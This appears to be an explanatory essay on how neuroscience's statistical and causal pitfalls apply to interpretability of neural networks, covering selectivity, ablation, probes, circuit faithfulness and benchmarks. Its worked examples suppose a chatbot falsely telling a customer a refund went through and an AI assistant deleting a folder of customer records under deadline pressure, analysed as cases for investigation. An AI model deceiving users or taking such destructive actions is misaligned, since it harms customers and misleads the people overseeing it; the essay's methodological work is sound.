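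Counting only very strong activity may help. If the feature exceeds a higher threshold on 50% of deceptive texts and 0.1% of others, the Bayes factor is 500, which raises even a 1% prior probability of deception to 83%. The investigator has to choose the threshold before looking at the transcript, and measure both rates on similar conversations already known to be deceptive or not.

### Selectivity measured against chance

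These calculations depend on how selective a feature is, and a researcher who tests many features against many concepts will find some that look selective by chance. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) developed a significance test for this problem. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one thing, such as a person's grandmother. The paper studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, when it was predicting outcomes for emergency patients. The concepts were the patients' diagnoses.

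The study measured the mutual information between each neuron and each diagnosis, which is how much the neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. It then scored how unusual that amount was among all the neurons. A neuron's selectivity for a diagnosis is that diagnosis's share of the neuron's total score. The study picked the best pair of neuron and diagnosis on each of four prediction tasks, and two of the four pairs were significant after correction for the number of tests. The highest selectivity was 0.73 out of 1, so the study found no grandmother cells.

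Their formula for chance results assumes that diagnoses are unrelated, but many occur together, and some are subtypes of others. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, replaced the formula with a permutation test. They shuffled whole sets of diagnoses between patients, which broke the link with the neurons but kept each set intact. They also corrected for the number of pairs by comparing each score with the highest scores from the shuffled data. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were both significantly informative about a diagnosis and selective for it.

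The two studies used the same four tasks, but their best pairs had no diagnoses in common. The first study's were transport accidents and congenital malformations, while the second's included heart failure, cancer and depression. The second study also used a newer version of TabPFN and excluded diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases, so the change of test may not be the reason. Whatever the reason, a significant label from one such analysis may not appear in the next.

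A neuron's measured selectivity also depends on which concepts the researchers test. Both studies warn that a shorter list of concepts tends to give higher values, and that a neuron that responds mainly to something missing from the list can still look selective for something on it. A permutation test detects neither this problem nor an overlap between two causes. The transistors tuned to screen brightness would probably have passed one, because their activity did vary with brightness.

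### Selective neurons and important neurons

A neuron can be highly selective without mattering much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in networks that classify images, using a measure modelled on one from neuroscience:

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the neuron's average activity for the class that activates it most, and *b* is its average activity for all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

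Morcos and colleagues then set each neuron's activity to zero and measured how much the network's performance fell. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the fall in performance was only 0.095. In one that classified small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that trying to understand networks through their most selective neurons may mislead researchers.

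Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average performance hides the damage done by removing a unit. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

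Zhou and colleagues confirmed that, across all units, selectivity poorly predicts how much removing a unit lowers overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the damage to the worst-affected class. Part of that damage may be due to chance, because the worst of 365 results will look bad even if a unit has no special role. The match between the damage and the units' labels is better evidence of special roles. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy most for waterfalls, fountains and hot springs, with a 50-point drop for waterfalls.

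An ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective neurons, because the rest of the network learned to work with them present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). The networks became much less selective but performed about as well, and some performed better. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later reported that selectivity matters early in training. So a finished network may depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even though another network could recognise them without one.

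### Large weights on channels without a signal

Researchers also name neurons and brain regions after the weights that a classifier or probe gives them. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, analysed the problem mentioned earlier, that a classifier may give a large weight to a region that only helps it cancel noise. In their simplest example, the disturbance is something like the heartbeat, and two electrodes record:

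*x*₁ = signal + disturbance

*x*₂ = disturbance

The best decoder, *x*₁ − *x*₂, recovers the signal exactly and gives the two channels weights of equal size.

The misleading weight can even be the larger one. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the condition the classifier had to detect, and the second had almost none. The best classifier gave the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output had a correlation of 0.92 with the condition. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

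*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls variables like *x*₂ suppressors and gives a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model can predict the disease better by adjusting for age, so it gives weight to age as well.

For linear classifiers, Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to calculate how each channel varies together with the classifier's output. When the signal and the disturbance are independent, this gives

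covariance of *x*₁ with the output = variance of the signal

covariance of *x*₂ with the output = 0

The result correctly shows the signal in the first channel only. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that this calculation completely removes the influence of suppressors for one standard type of linear classifier.

A probe on a language model can mislead in the same way. Suppose one neuron's activity depends on both deception and the length of the text, and another's depends only on length. A probe for deception will give the second neuron a large negative weight to cancel out the effect of length, and a researcher might name that neuron the honesty neuron.

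The weights do show what the probe uses. If a later layer also subtracts the second neuron from the first, removing the second will damage the network's detection of deception. An ablation would correctly identify that neuron as important, even though the neuron doesn't represent deception or honesty. The covariances show where the signal is present, but not whether the network uses it there.

### Discovery scores and the effects of interventions

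Researchers often choose features by how their activity varies with a behaviour, and then change those features to control it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined whether the scores used for the choice reveal what the change will do. They proved that in general they don't. One of their examples has two units whose activity is always equal and an output that depends only on the second:

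first unit = *x*, second unit = *x*

output = second unit

On natural inputs, the first unit predicts the output perfectly, so a probe of that unit implies that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising it has no effect. Testing more natural inputs wouldn't reveal the error, because the units always have the same value on such inputs.

Haufe and colleagues' distinction accounts for part of this error. When a feature becomes more active in natural text, other activity changes with it, and the probe's prediction includes the effects of all these changes, whereas an intervention changes only the feature. The prediction can also fail because the output responds to small changes differently than the trend across texts suggests, or because the edit's size and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts.

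Because researchers have complete access to a language model, they can calculate the gradient, which shows how much the output would change for a tiny change in each activation. Multiplying the gradient by the intended edit and averaging over prompts gives an estimate of the intervention's effect:

estimated effect = average of (edit × gradient)

Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with the probe's prediction in four language models on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others to measure effects. The table first gives the size of the gradient's estimate for adding a fixed amount of a feature, as a percentage of the probe's prediction. The last two columns show how often each method correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer.

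| Model | Gradient's estimate as a share of the probe's (median) | Correct direction, gradient | Correct direction, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe scored worse than a coin toss partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It read only the last position in the prompt, where many of the features were never active. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects overall.

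Ranking features by a statistical importance score can mislead. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave the word "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed this probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the correct answer. Guo and colleagues selected this example after seeing their results, but the score also did worse than the gradient across 28 cases in which they added each feature at its highest observed strength. The gradient ranked the feature with the largest effect first in 16 cases, and the importance score did so in three.

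The gradient should predict the effects of small edits well, since that is what it measures. The ablations are a stronger test because they remove all of a feature's activity. The estimate was inaccurate for much larger edits. When the researchers added features at five times their highest observed strength, the real effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size. Even an accurate estimate of how far an edit will move a particular answer doesn't show what the feature represents.

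### Labels that predict interventions

The best defence of feature labels is that some correctly predict what happens when researchers change the feature. When Zhou and colleagues tested their waterfall unit this way, accuracy fell most on the classes its label would suggest. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, praise a study of image-generating networks in which researchers identified groups of units and changed them to control whether windows or people appeared. Sharkey and colleagues describe another test, in which researchers replaced the parts of an image network that seemed to detect curves with simple handmade versions.

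One well-known neuron in a language network was selective for sentiment, but Morcos and Leavitt report that removing it hardly affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. This contradicts the claim that the network depended on that neuron. The neuron may still have represented sentiment, because other neurons may have carried the same information.

Morcos and Leavitt recommend making predictions specific enough to be proven wrong. If a network relies on individual neurons that detect curves, removing one should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing a more selective one should reduce it more. If the network instead spreads the information over many neurons, removing the direction in activation space that represents curves should reduce accuracy more than removing any one neuron.

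Researchers could test two rival labels for the deception feature. If the feature represents deception as a subject, it should fire when the model honestly summarises a crime novel, and suppressing it should make the summary worse. If it helps produce the model's own false statements, suppressing it should make those statements less frequent without affecting honest summaries. Changing random directions by the same amount should have neither effect.

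A label that passes such a test is supported by more than correlation, but the test doesn't show that the feature caused the behaviour on a particular occasion. A strong artificial boost may produce behaviour that the feature never causes at its normal strength. Guo and colleagues also cite several studies in which the features that were active on a subject were rarely the ones that affected what the model wrote about it. Researchers therefore have to check both what activates a feature and how it affects the output.

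In the false refund case, the investigator could rerun the conversation up to the false statement while holding the feature at the level it had in a similar honest conversation. If the chatbot then stops claiming that the refund went through, and doing the same to other features doesn't stop the claim, the feature probably contributed to it. If the chatbot still makes the claim, the feature may have been irrelevant, or another part of the network may have compensated for the change.

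## Which failures and which safeguards carry over

A failure in neuroscience is a warning for interpretability only if neural networks share its cause.

| Failure | Cause | Does the cause exist in neural networks? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs | Thousands of tests without a correction | Yes, often with far more candidates | Correct for the number of tests |
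| Resting people appeared to respond to an imaginary task | A wrong model of scanner noise | Scanner noise, no; wrong assumptions about chance, yes | Use permutation tests |
| Personality traits correlated almost perfectly with brain activity | Small samples; selection and measurement on the same data | Small samples, rarely; reused data, yes | Select and measure on separate data |
| The fMRI signal fell in tissue that was working harder | Indirect measurement | For activations, no; for features, partly | Check the instrument against a direct measurement |
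| Seventy teams disagreed about the same scans | Free choice of analysis | Yes | Fix the analysis in advance or report several |
| An active insula passed for love of a phone | Poor selectivity | Yes | Measure how often other processes produce the same activity |
| Transistors appeared tuned to brightness | Brightness changed together with the stage of the game | Yes | Vary one and hold the other constant |
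| A transistor appeared specific to Donkey Kong | Only one of the games tested needed a shared part | Yes | Test other behaviours that need the same operation |
| Finches lost their song when researchers silenced an area that does not supply it | Other areas suddenly lost a signal they relied on | Yes, and the network never adjusts | Substitute a normal signal instead of removing it |
| Eye movements recovered after the loss of a structure that controls them | A backup | Yes | Remove the suspected backup as well |

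### Problems that full access solves

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by an interpretability researcher, argues that artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs and return to the same neurons later. They also know the strength of every connection, which even a complete wiring map of a brain would not show. Different laboratories can study the same network, whereas a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it. There may also be less to study. The essay puts the first visual area of the human brain at about 150 million neurons and the early layers of one image network at about 1,000 distinct neurons, because the network repeats the same weights across the image.

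Scanner noise has no counterpart in neural-network interpretability. The same network gives the same activations for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences, so unreliable measurements don't limit how high a correlation can be the way they do in brain imaging.

Small samples are mostly avoidable too, since researchers can generate thousands of prompts. But prompts written from the same template tend to behave alike. If a study uses *T* templates with *m* prompts each, the standard error of the average effect is

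√(*B*²/*T* + *W*²/(*T* × *m*))

where *B* is the standard deviation of the effect between templates and *W* is its standard deviation among prompts from one template. Suppose there are 10 templates with 1,000 prompts each, *B* is 0.5 and *W* is 1. The standard error is about 0.16. A researcher who treated the 10,000 prompts as independent would calculate 0.011, which is 14 times too small. Adding prompts to the same templates would barely help, just as scanning the same 13 people again says little about people in general.

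Researchers can measure a network's activations directly, because these are the numbers the network computes with. They measure features less directly, using a sparse autoencoder to estimate how active each one is. The autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out some of the network's activity, so someone who reads "urgency" off a feature still depends on an imperfect instrument.

Controlling the input doesn't guarantee a valid measurement either. The essay recommends starting from random noise and adjusting an image until it strongly activates a neuron, on the grounds that anything in the final image must have helped activate it. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which such images contained convincing structure that was only weakly tied to the network's computation.

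Researchers can also undo an ablation and repeat it exactly. But *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to testing interpretability claims, warns that some of the damage may come from the network's inability to adjust rather than from losing what the removed part did. The guide contrasts ablations with brain lesions, whose effects it calls permanent, but they weren't permanent in the finches and rats that recovered within days.

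### Problems that remain or get worse

Poor selectivity, redundancy and confusion between an effect and a function would remain problems even if researchers could measure a network perfectly. A feature that responds to five subjects would still respond to all five, and a backup head would still hide the effect of an ablation.

Searching many candidates is a larger problem in interpretability than it was in the salmon study. The GPT-4 sparse autoencoder mentioned earlier had 16 million features. At the salmon study's threshold of 0.001, about 16,000 of them would pass by chance. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/16,000,000, or about 0.000000003, which is 5.8 standard deviations.

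Interpretability researchers can collect enough data for even weak correlations to survive this correction. With 10,000 independent texts, a correlation of about 0.06 passes. In a study of 13 people, even the correlation of 0.88 reported for social rejection would fail. But a correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation, so with this much data, most features that pass may have associations that are real but too weak to explain much.

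Experiments that are quick and easy to run create a risk that the correction doesn't cover. Suppose an investigator can choose among 20 features, five replacement values, four strengths and three measures of the output. That makes 1,200 possible experiments, which a computer may finish in an afternoon. If 1% of them seem to work for irrelevant reasons, the investigator will have 12 apparent successes to choose from. A neuroscientist who needed a new animal for each experiment would have run far fewer.

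AI agents can now do this searching too. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, an agent that explains the parts of an already located circuit. It observes a part, proposes what the part does, and writes and runs an experiment to test the proposal. If the result refutes the proposal, HyVE makes another. Scientists work this way too, but repeating the loop until a test succeeds is also a search for a story that fits. The number of rejected proposals should therefore be reported with the result, and the surviving proposal needs a test on new prompts. Software can log every run automatically, so a complete record should be easier to keep than in a brain-imaging laboratory. Preregistration can help for the same reason it does in neuroscience, but only if the investigator writes the plan before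 running the quick experiments.

### Whether the chip's lesson applies

Jonas and Kording had full access to the microprocessor they studied, and their analyses still produced false accounts of how it works, so access alone doesn't protect researchers from such accounts. Their study is therefore relevant to neural networks, even though researchers have full access to those too.

The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, takes this side. It notes that researchers have known for nearly a decade that neuroscience's tools can fail on "even modestly complex computational circuitry". It adds that interventions can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network, and that editing weights outside the part thought to be responsible can change the same output.

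The history of neuroscience also gives little reason to expect that better data will be enough. Ba (2025) writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that a decade of major advances in recording brain activity has not produced a theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour. Vilas and colleagues note that neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but understood what each one did only after somebody proposed the steps of the computation.

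The optimists' best reply is that full access to a network allows new kinds of experiment. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* urges researchers to exploit their advantages "as ruthlessly as possible", and mentions a project that rebuilt a large part of an image network by hand and inserted it into the original. A false account would probably fail that test. Jonas and Kording deliberately kept to methods that neuroscientists use on brains, so their results are a direct warning to researchers who study a network with tuning curves and single ablations, and a weaker one to those who can rebuild the part and show that it works.

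### Limits of computational complexity

Even with complete access, some questions about a network may take too long to answer. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that understanding a circuit can remain computationally hard even when there are no practical obstacles to studying it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed the questions that interpretability researchers ask, using multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of every layer of a language model.

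In the table, "feasible" means that the time needed grows manageably with the size of the network. "Intractable" means that no method can guarantee manageable growth unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Feasible |
| Which circuit gives the network's answer on one input, and what is one neuron it can't do without? | Feasible |
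| Is there a circuit below a given size that gives the network's answer on one input? | Intractable |
| Is there one that gives the network's answer on every input? | Harder still |
| Is there a set of neurons below a given size whose removal changes the answer? | Intractable |
| Does the answer survive every possible removal from a given group of neurons? | Feasible if the group is small |

The second question is easy because a researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the network's answer changes. The neurons present just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the neuron whose removal changed the answer is essential to it. But any number of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods for finding circuits, which also remove parts one by one, are solving this easier problem. That would explain why Shi and colleagues could delete about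 half the connections in one well-known GPT-2 circuit with little loss.

The fourth question is harder than the third because even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. A researcher can check it on one input by running it once and comparing its answer with the network's. But a network with 100 binary input units has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so a circuit can pass every test anyone runs and still fail on other inputs.

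Searching for selective neurons is computationally feasible, but it provides some of the weakest evidence about mechanisms. A researcher who does whatever is computationally easy will therefore find many selective neurons and few complete circuits.

These proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the problems easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. The researchers also show that some of the intractable questions can be converted into a standard logic problem that existing methods often solve well in practice. Investigators also rarely need the smallest circuit. They can test a much narrower question, such as whether one feature contributed to one deletion, in a limited number of runs. The proofs are a reason to distrust claims of a complete explanation, but investigators can still refute a specific one.

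### A logic of inference

Hu and colleagues think the main difficulty is reasoning from a result to a claim. The tools for finding features and circuits have improved quickly, but interpretability researchers have no general rules for what a finding establishes. Their November 2026 paper proposes six questions, which a researcher can take in any order and revisit.

1. How much does the result depend on the method? For example, the results of activation patching can change with the way researchers alter the prompt and score the output.
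2. Is this the right kind of thing to study? Researchers should treat the choice of a neuron, a feature or a circuit as a hypothesis. After finding a selective neuron, they can check whether the other neurons carry the same information without it. After finding a pattern across many neurons, they can check whether a few of them are enough.
3. Does the network use the information? Removing or changing it should alter later activity in the expected way.
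4. What operation does the part perform? The researcher states the operation and predicts where and when an intervention will have effects, which later quantities will change, and which will stay the same.
5. How do the parts depend on each other? For example, silencing one side and then both sides of the motor area in mice showed that either side could restore the other's activity.
6. What stays the same under other conditions? Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features that nevertheless span much the same set of directions. A claim about that set would then be more secure than a claim about any one feature.

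After answering the last question, the researcher may have to return to the second. If individual features change from one autoencoder to the next, they may have been the wrong thing to study.

Hu and colleagues draw these distinctions from the history of neuroscience. Researchers first asked what a single face-selective cell explains, then what information many cells carry together, and finally how their combined activity develops over time. Each step replaced a broad question about how the brain recognises objects with a more precise one.

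The paper also covers scientists who study a network to learn about something else, such as those who study a model trained on biological data to learn about biology. The network may predict the data through a different mechanism from the one that produced them in nature. A mechanism found inside the network is therefore a hypothesis about biology, and only evidence from outside the network can confirm it.

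The six questions would have exposed the false story about the Donkey Kong transistor, because "needed for Donkey Kong" doesn't name an operation. They would be less effective against an error like the dead salmon, because none of them covers how many candidates the researcher tried. A researcher who found a feature by luck among thousands could still reach the later questions with a plausible story about it. The paper also offers an argument but no experiment, and nobody has yet shown that researchers who follow its questions make fewer mistakes. The questions work best as a supplement to statistical corrections.

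### Models with a known mechanism

Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to try their methods on systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers can do this more easily, because they can build a network around a mechanism of their choice.

Khan and colleagues describe how a compiler called Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "x a x x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. In the first layer, artificial neurons mark each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't. In the second, an attention head averages the marks up to each position. An interpretability method that works should recover both steps.

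The weights of a compiled network look quite different from those of a trained one. InterpBench, a collection of networks with known circuits, therefore trains a new transformer to match each compiled one, penalising any contribution from parts outside the intended circuit. The MIB benchmark provides a standard way to compare methods for locating circuits, but its circuit scores measure how faithfully a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, so a high score does not establish that the circuit matches a known mechanism.

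Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 parts, using four language models to run it. For each part, HyVE chose one of five general roles and wrote a description. It also had to work out the whole circuit's task. Two of the four models also graded the written answers, and only the lower grade counted, which reduced the effect of a model favouring its own answers.

| Measure | Best model | Weakest model |
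|---|---|---|
| Correct general role | 79% | 67% |
| Quality of the description (maximum 100%) | 59% | 25% |
| Correct task for the whole circuit | 83% | 25% |

The most common role accounts for 72 of the 163 parts, so always choosing it would score 44%. The weakest model did much better than that at choosing roles but usually couldn't describe what the parts did. A correct short label is therefore poor evidence that an investigator understands a mechanism. The stronger models generally proposed reasonable hypotheses, and more of their failures came from incomplete tests and code that didn't run. More capable models have appeared since the study, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

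Known answers also allow researchers to test the scores that they use to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined the usual one, called faithfulness. It compares the output probabilities of the circuit with those of the whole model:

faithfulness = −(average divergence between the two sets of probabilities)

Researchers calculate a circuit's faithfulness after replacing all signals from outside the circuit. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits by how often each gave the model's own answer on new prompts. They then counted the pairs in which the circuit that matched the model less often had the higher faithfulness. The table gives the results for circuits found by four automatic methods.

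| Replacement for outside signals | Ordinary language models | InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| Values from other prompts | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Averages | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

With replacement values from other prompts, a circuit wrongly given the higher faithfulness score usually agreed with the model only one or two percentage points less often than the better circuit. With zeros, the gap could be much larger. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues compared the built-in circuit with altered versions of it. When they used zeros, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 72% of the comparisons, and it agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. Values from other prompts did better partly because the study's test on new prompts used the same kind of replacement.

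Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the replacement signals, which make the circuit work under conditions that never occur in the intact model. They chose 100 pairs that the score had persistently misranked and restored some of the original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them. They tried restoring up to 50 different sets of signals for each pair, which made a chance correction more likely, but they counted a correction only if it also held on new prompts.

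The score was wrong about twice as often in ordinary models as in InterpBench, except with zeros, where the gap was smaller. The two groups also differ in their tasks and circuits, so ordinary training itself may not be the cause. Even so, the error rate on InterpBench would have been a poor guide to the rate in ordinary models.

Another reason for caution is that InterpBench's networks are trained with a penalty on contributions from outside the circuit. This discourages backups like the ones in GPT-2, so a method that can't detect backups may score as well on this benchmark as one that can. The circuits are also small, with two parts on average and ten at most in the set that Khan and colleagues used.

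Published circuits from ordinary models are not a reliable substitute for known answers. Geng and colleagues found that the circuit for choosing between two names matched the model's answer on 99% of prompts, but the circuit for completing program documentation matched it on only 34%. Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. The best model explained eight of the circuit's ten parts correctly, but nobody designed this circuit, so there is no program to confirm what the parts do. The published analysis may also have been in an agent's training data.

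Researchers don't know what mechanism a normally trained network has learned, but a network forced to use a known mechanism may be unrealistic. Planting a mechanism in an ordinary model, as Liu and Chen did with their hidden pathways, is a reasonable compromise. The rest of the network keeps its redundancy and shared parts, although the planted mechanism may be easier or harder to find than a learned one. Researchers shouldn't trust a method on a real incident if it fails such a test, but passing justifies some confidence in the method for similar mechanisms.

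### A deleted folder and a feature labelled "urgency"

Suppose a user asks a company's AI assistant to free disk space and mentions that a release is due in ten minutes. The assistant deletes a folder of customer records. Investigators find that a feature labelled "urgency" was active just before the deletion. When they set the feature to zero and rerun the session, the assistant keeps the folder. They conclude that the deadline caused the deletion and propose suppressing the feature in the product.

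They first need to know how often the unchanged assistant deletes the folder. Assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so the same session can end differently from run to run. If the unchanged assistant deletes the folder in 31% of runs, a single run with the change has a 69% chance of leaving the folder in place even if the change does nothing. A few hundred runs with and without the change would show whether it has any effect.

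The investigators also have to disclose how they found the feature. Suppose 12% of equally active features prevent the deletion when set to zero. If the investigators tried 20 features with plausible labels, the probability that at least one would work, assuming the results are independent, is

1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.92

They should therefore test the chosen feature on similar sessions not used in the search and compare it with random features of the same strength.

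The label needs its own check. If the feature is active in most sessions in which the assistant runs commands, with or without a deadline, its activity is weak evidence of urgency. If a network with random weights produces an equally good "urgency" feature, the label may reflect only words such as "deadline" in the prompt.

Next, the investigators can repeat the intervention with a more natural value and measure other behaviours. *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends a grid of parts and tasks, because a part specific to one task should affect that task far more than the others. Here are some invented results.

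| Version of the assistant | Deletes the customer folder | Deletes temporary files on request | Writes a new file on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31% | 96% | 97% |
| "Urgency" set to zero | 4% | 22% | 35% |
| "Urgency" set to its level in a calm session | 30% | 95% | 97% |

Setting the feature to zero prevents most of the deletions, but it also prevents most other work with files. Setting it to the value it has in a calm session changes almost nothing. The assistant seems to need some ordinary level of this activity to use files, and the information about urgency makes no difference.

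The investigators can check this without intervening on the network. Suppose they remove the deadline from the request and the assistant still deletes the folder, which is called "tmp_export", in 30% of runs. When they rename the folder "customer_records", the rate falls to 2%, with or without a deadline. The folder's name now looks like the cause, but this is still a finding about behaviour. To make a claim about mechanism, they would have to find where the network represents the folder as temporary, replace that activity with its value from a session with the other name, and predict the result.

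The experiments could also have supported the original story. Setting the feature to its calm level might have reduced the deletions to 3% and left the other tasks unaffected, and removing the deadline might have done the same. The investigators would then raise the feature to its urgent level in calm sessions and see whether deletions increased. They would also make a new prediction, such as that the assistant skips backups when the feature is high. If they still wanted to suppress the feature, they would have to check that the deletions didn't return through another mechanism in longer sessions.

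The investigators can also test their own procedure. A colleague trains one copy of the assistant to delete folders when there is a deadline, and another to delete folders with temporary-sounding names. The investigators then examine both copies without knowing which is which. If they conclude that urgency was the cause both times, their procedure can't distinguish the two causes, and its result for the real incident is weak evidence.
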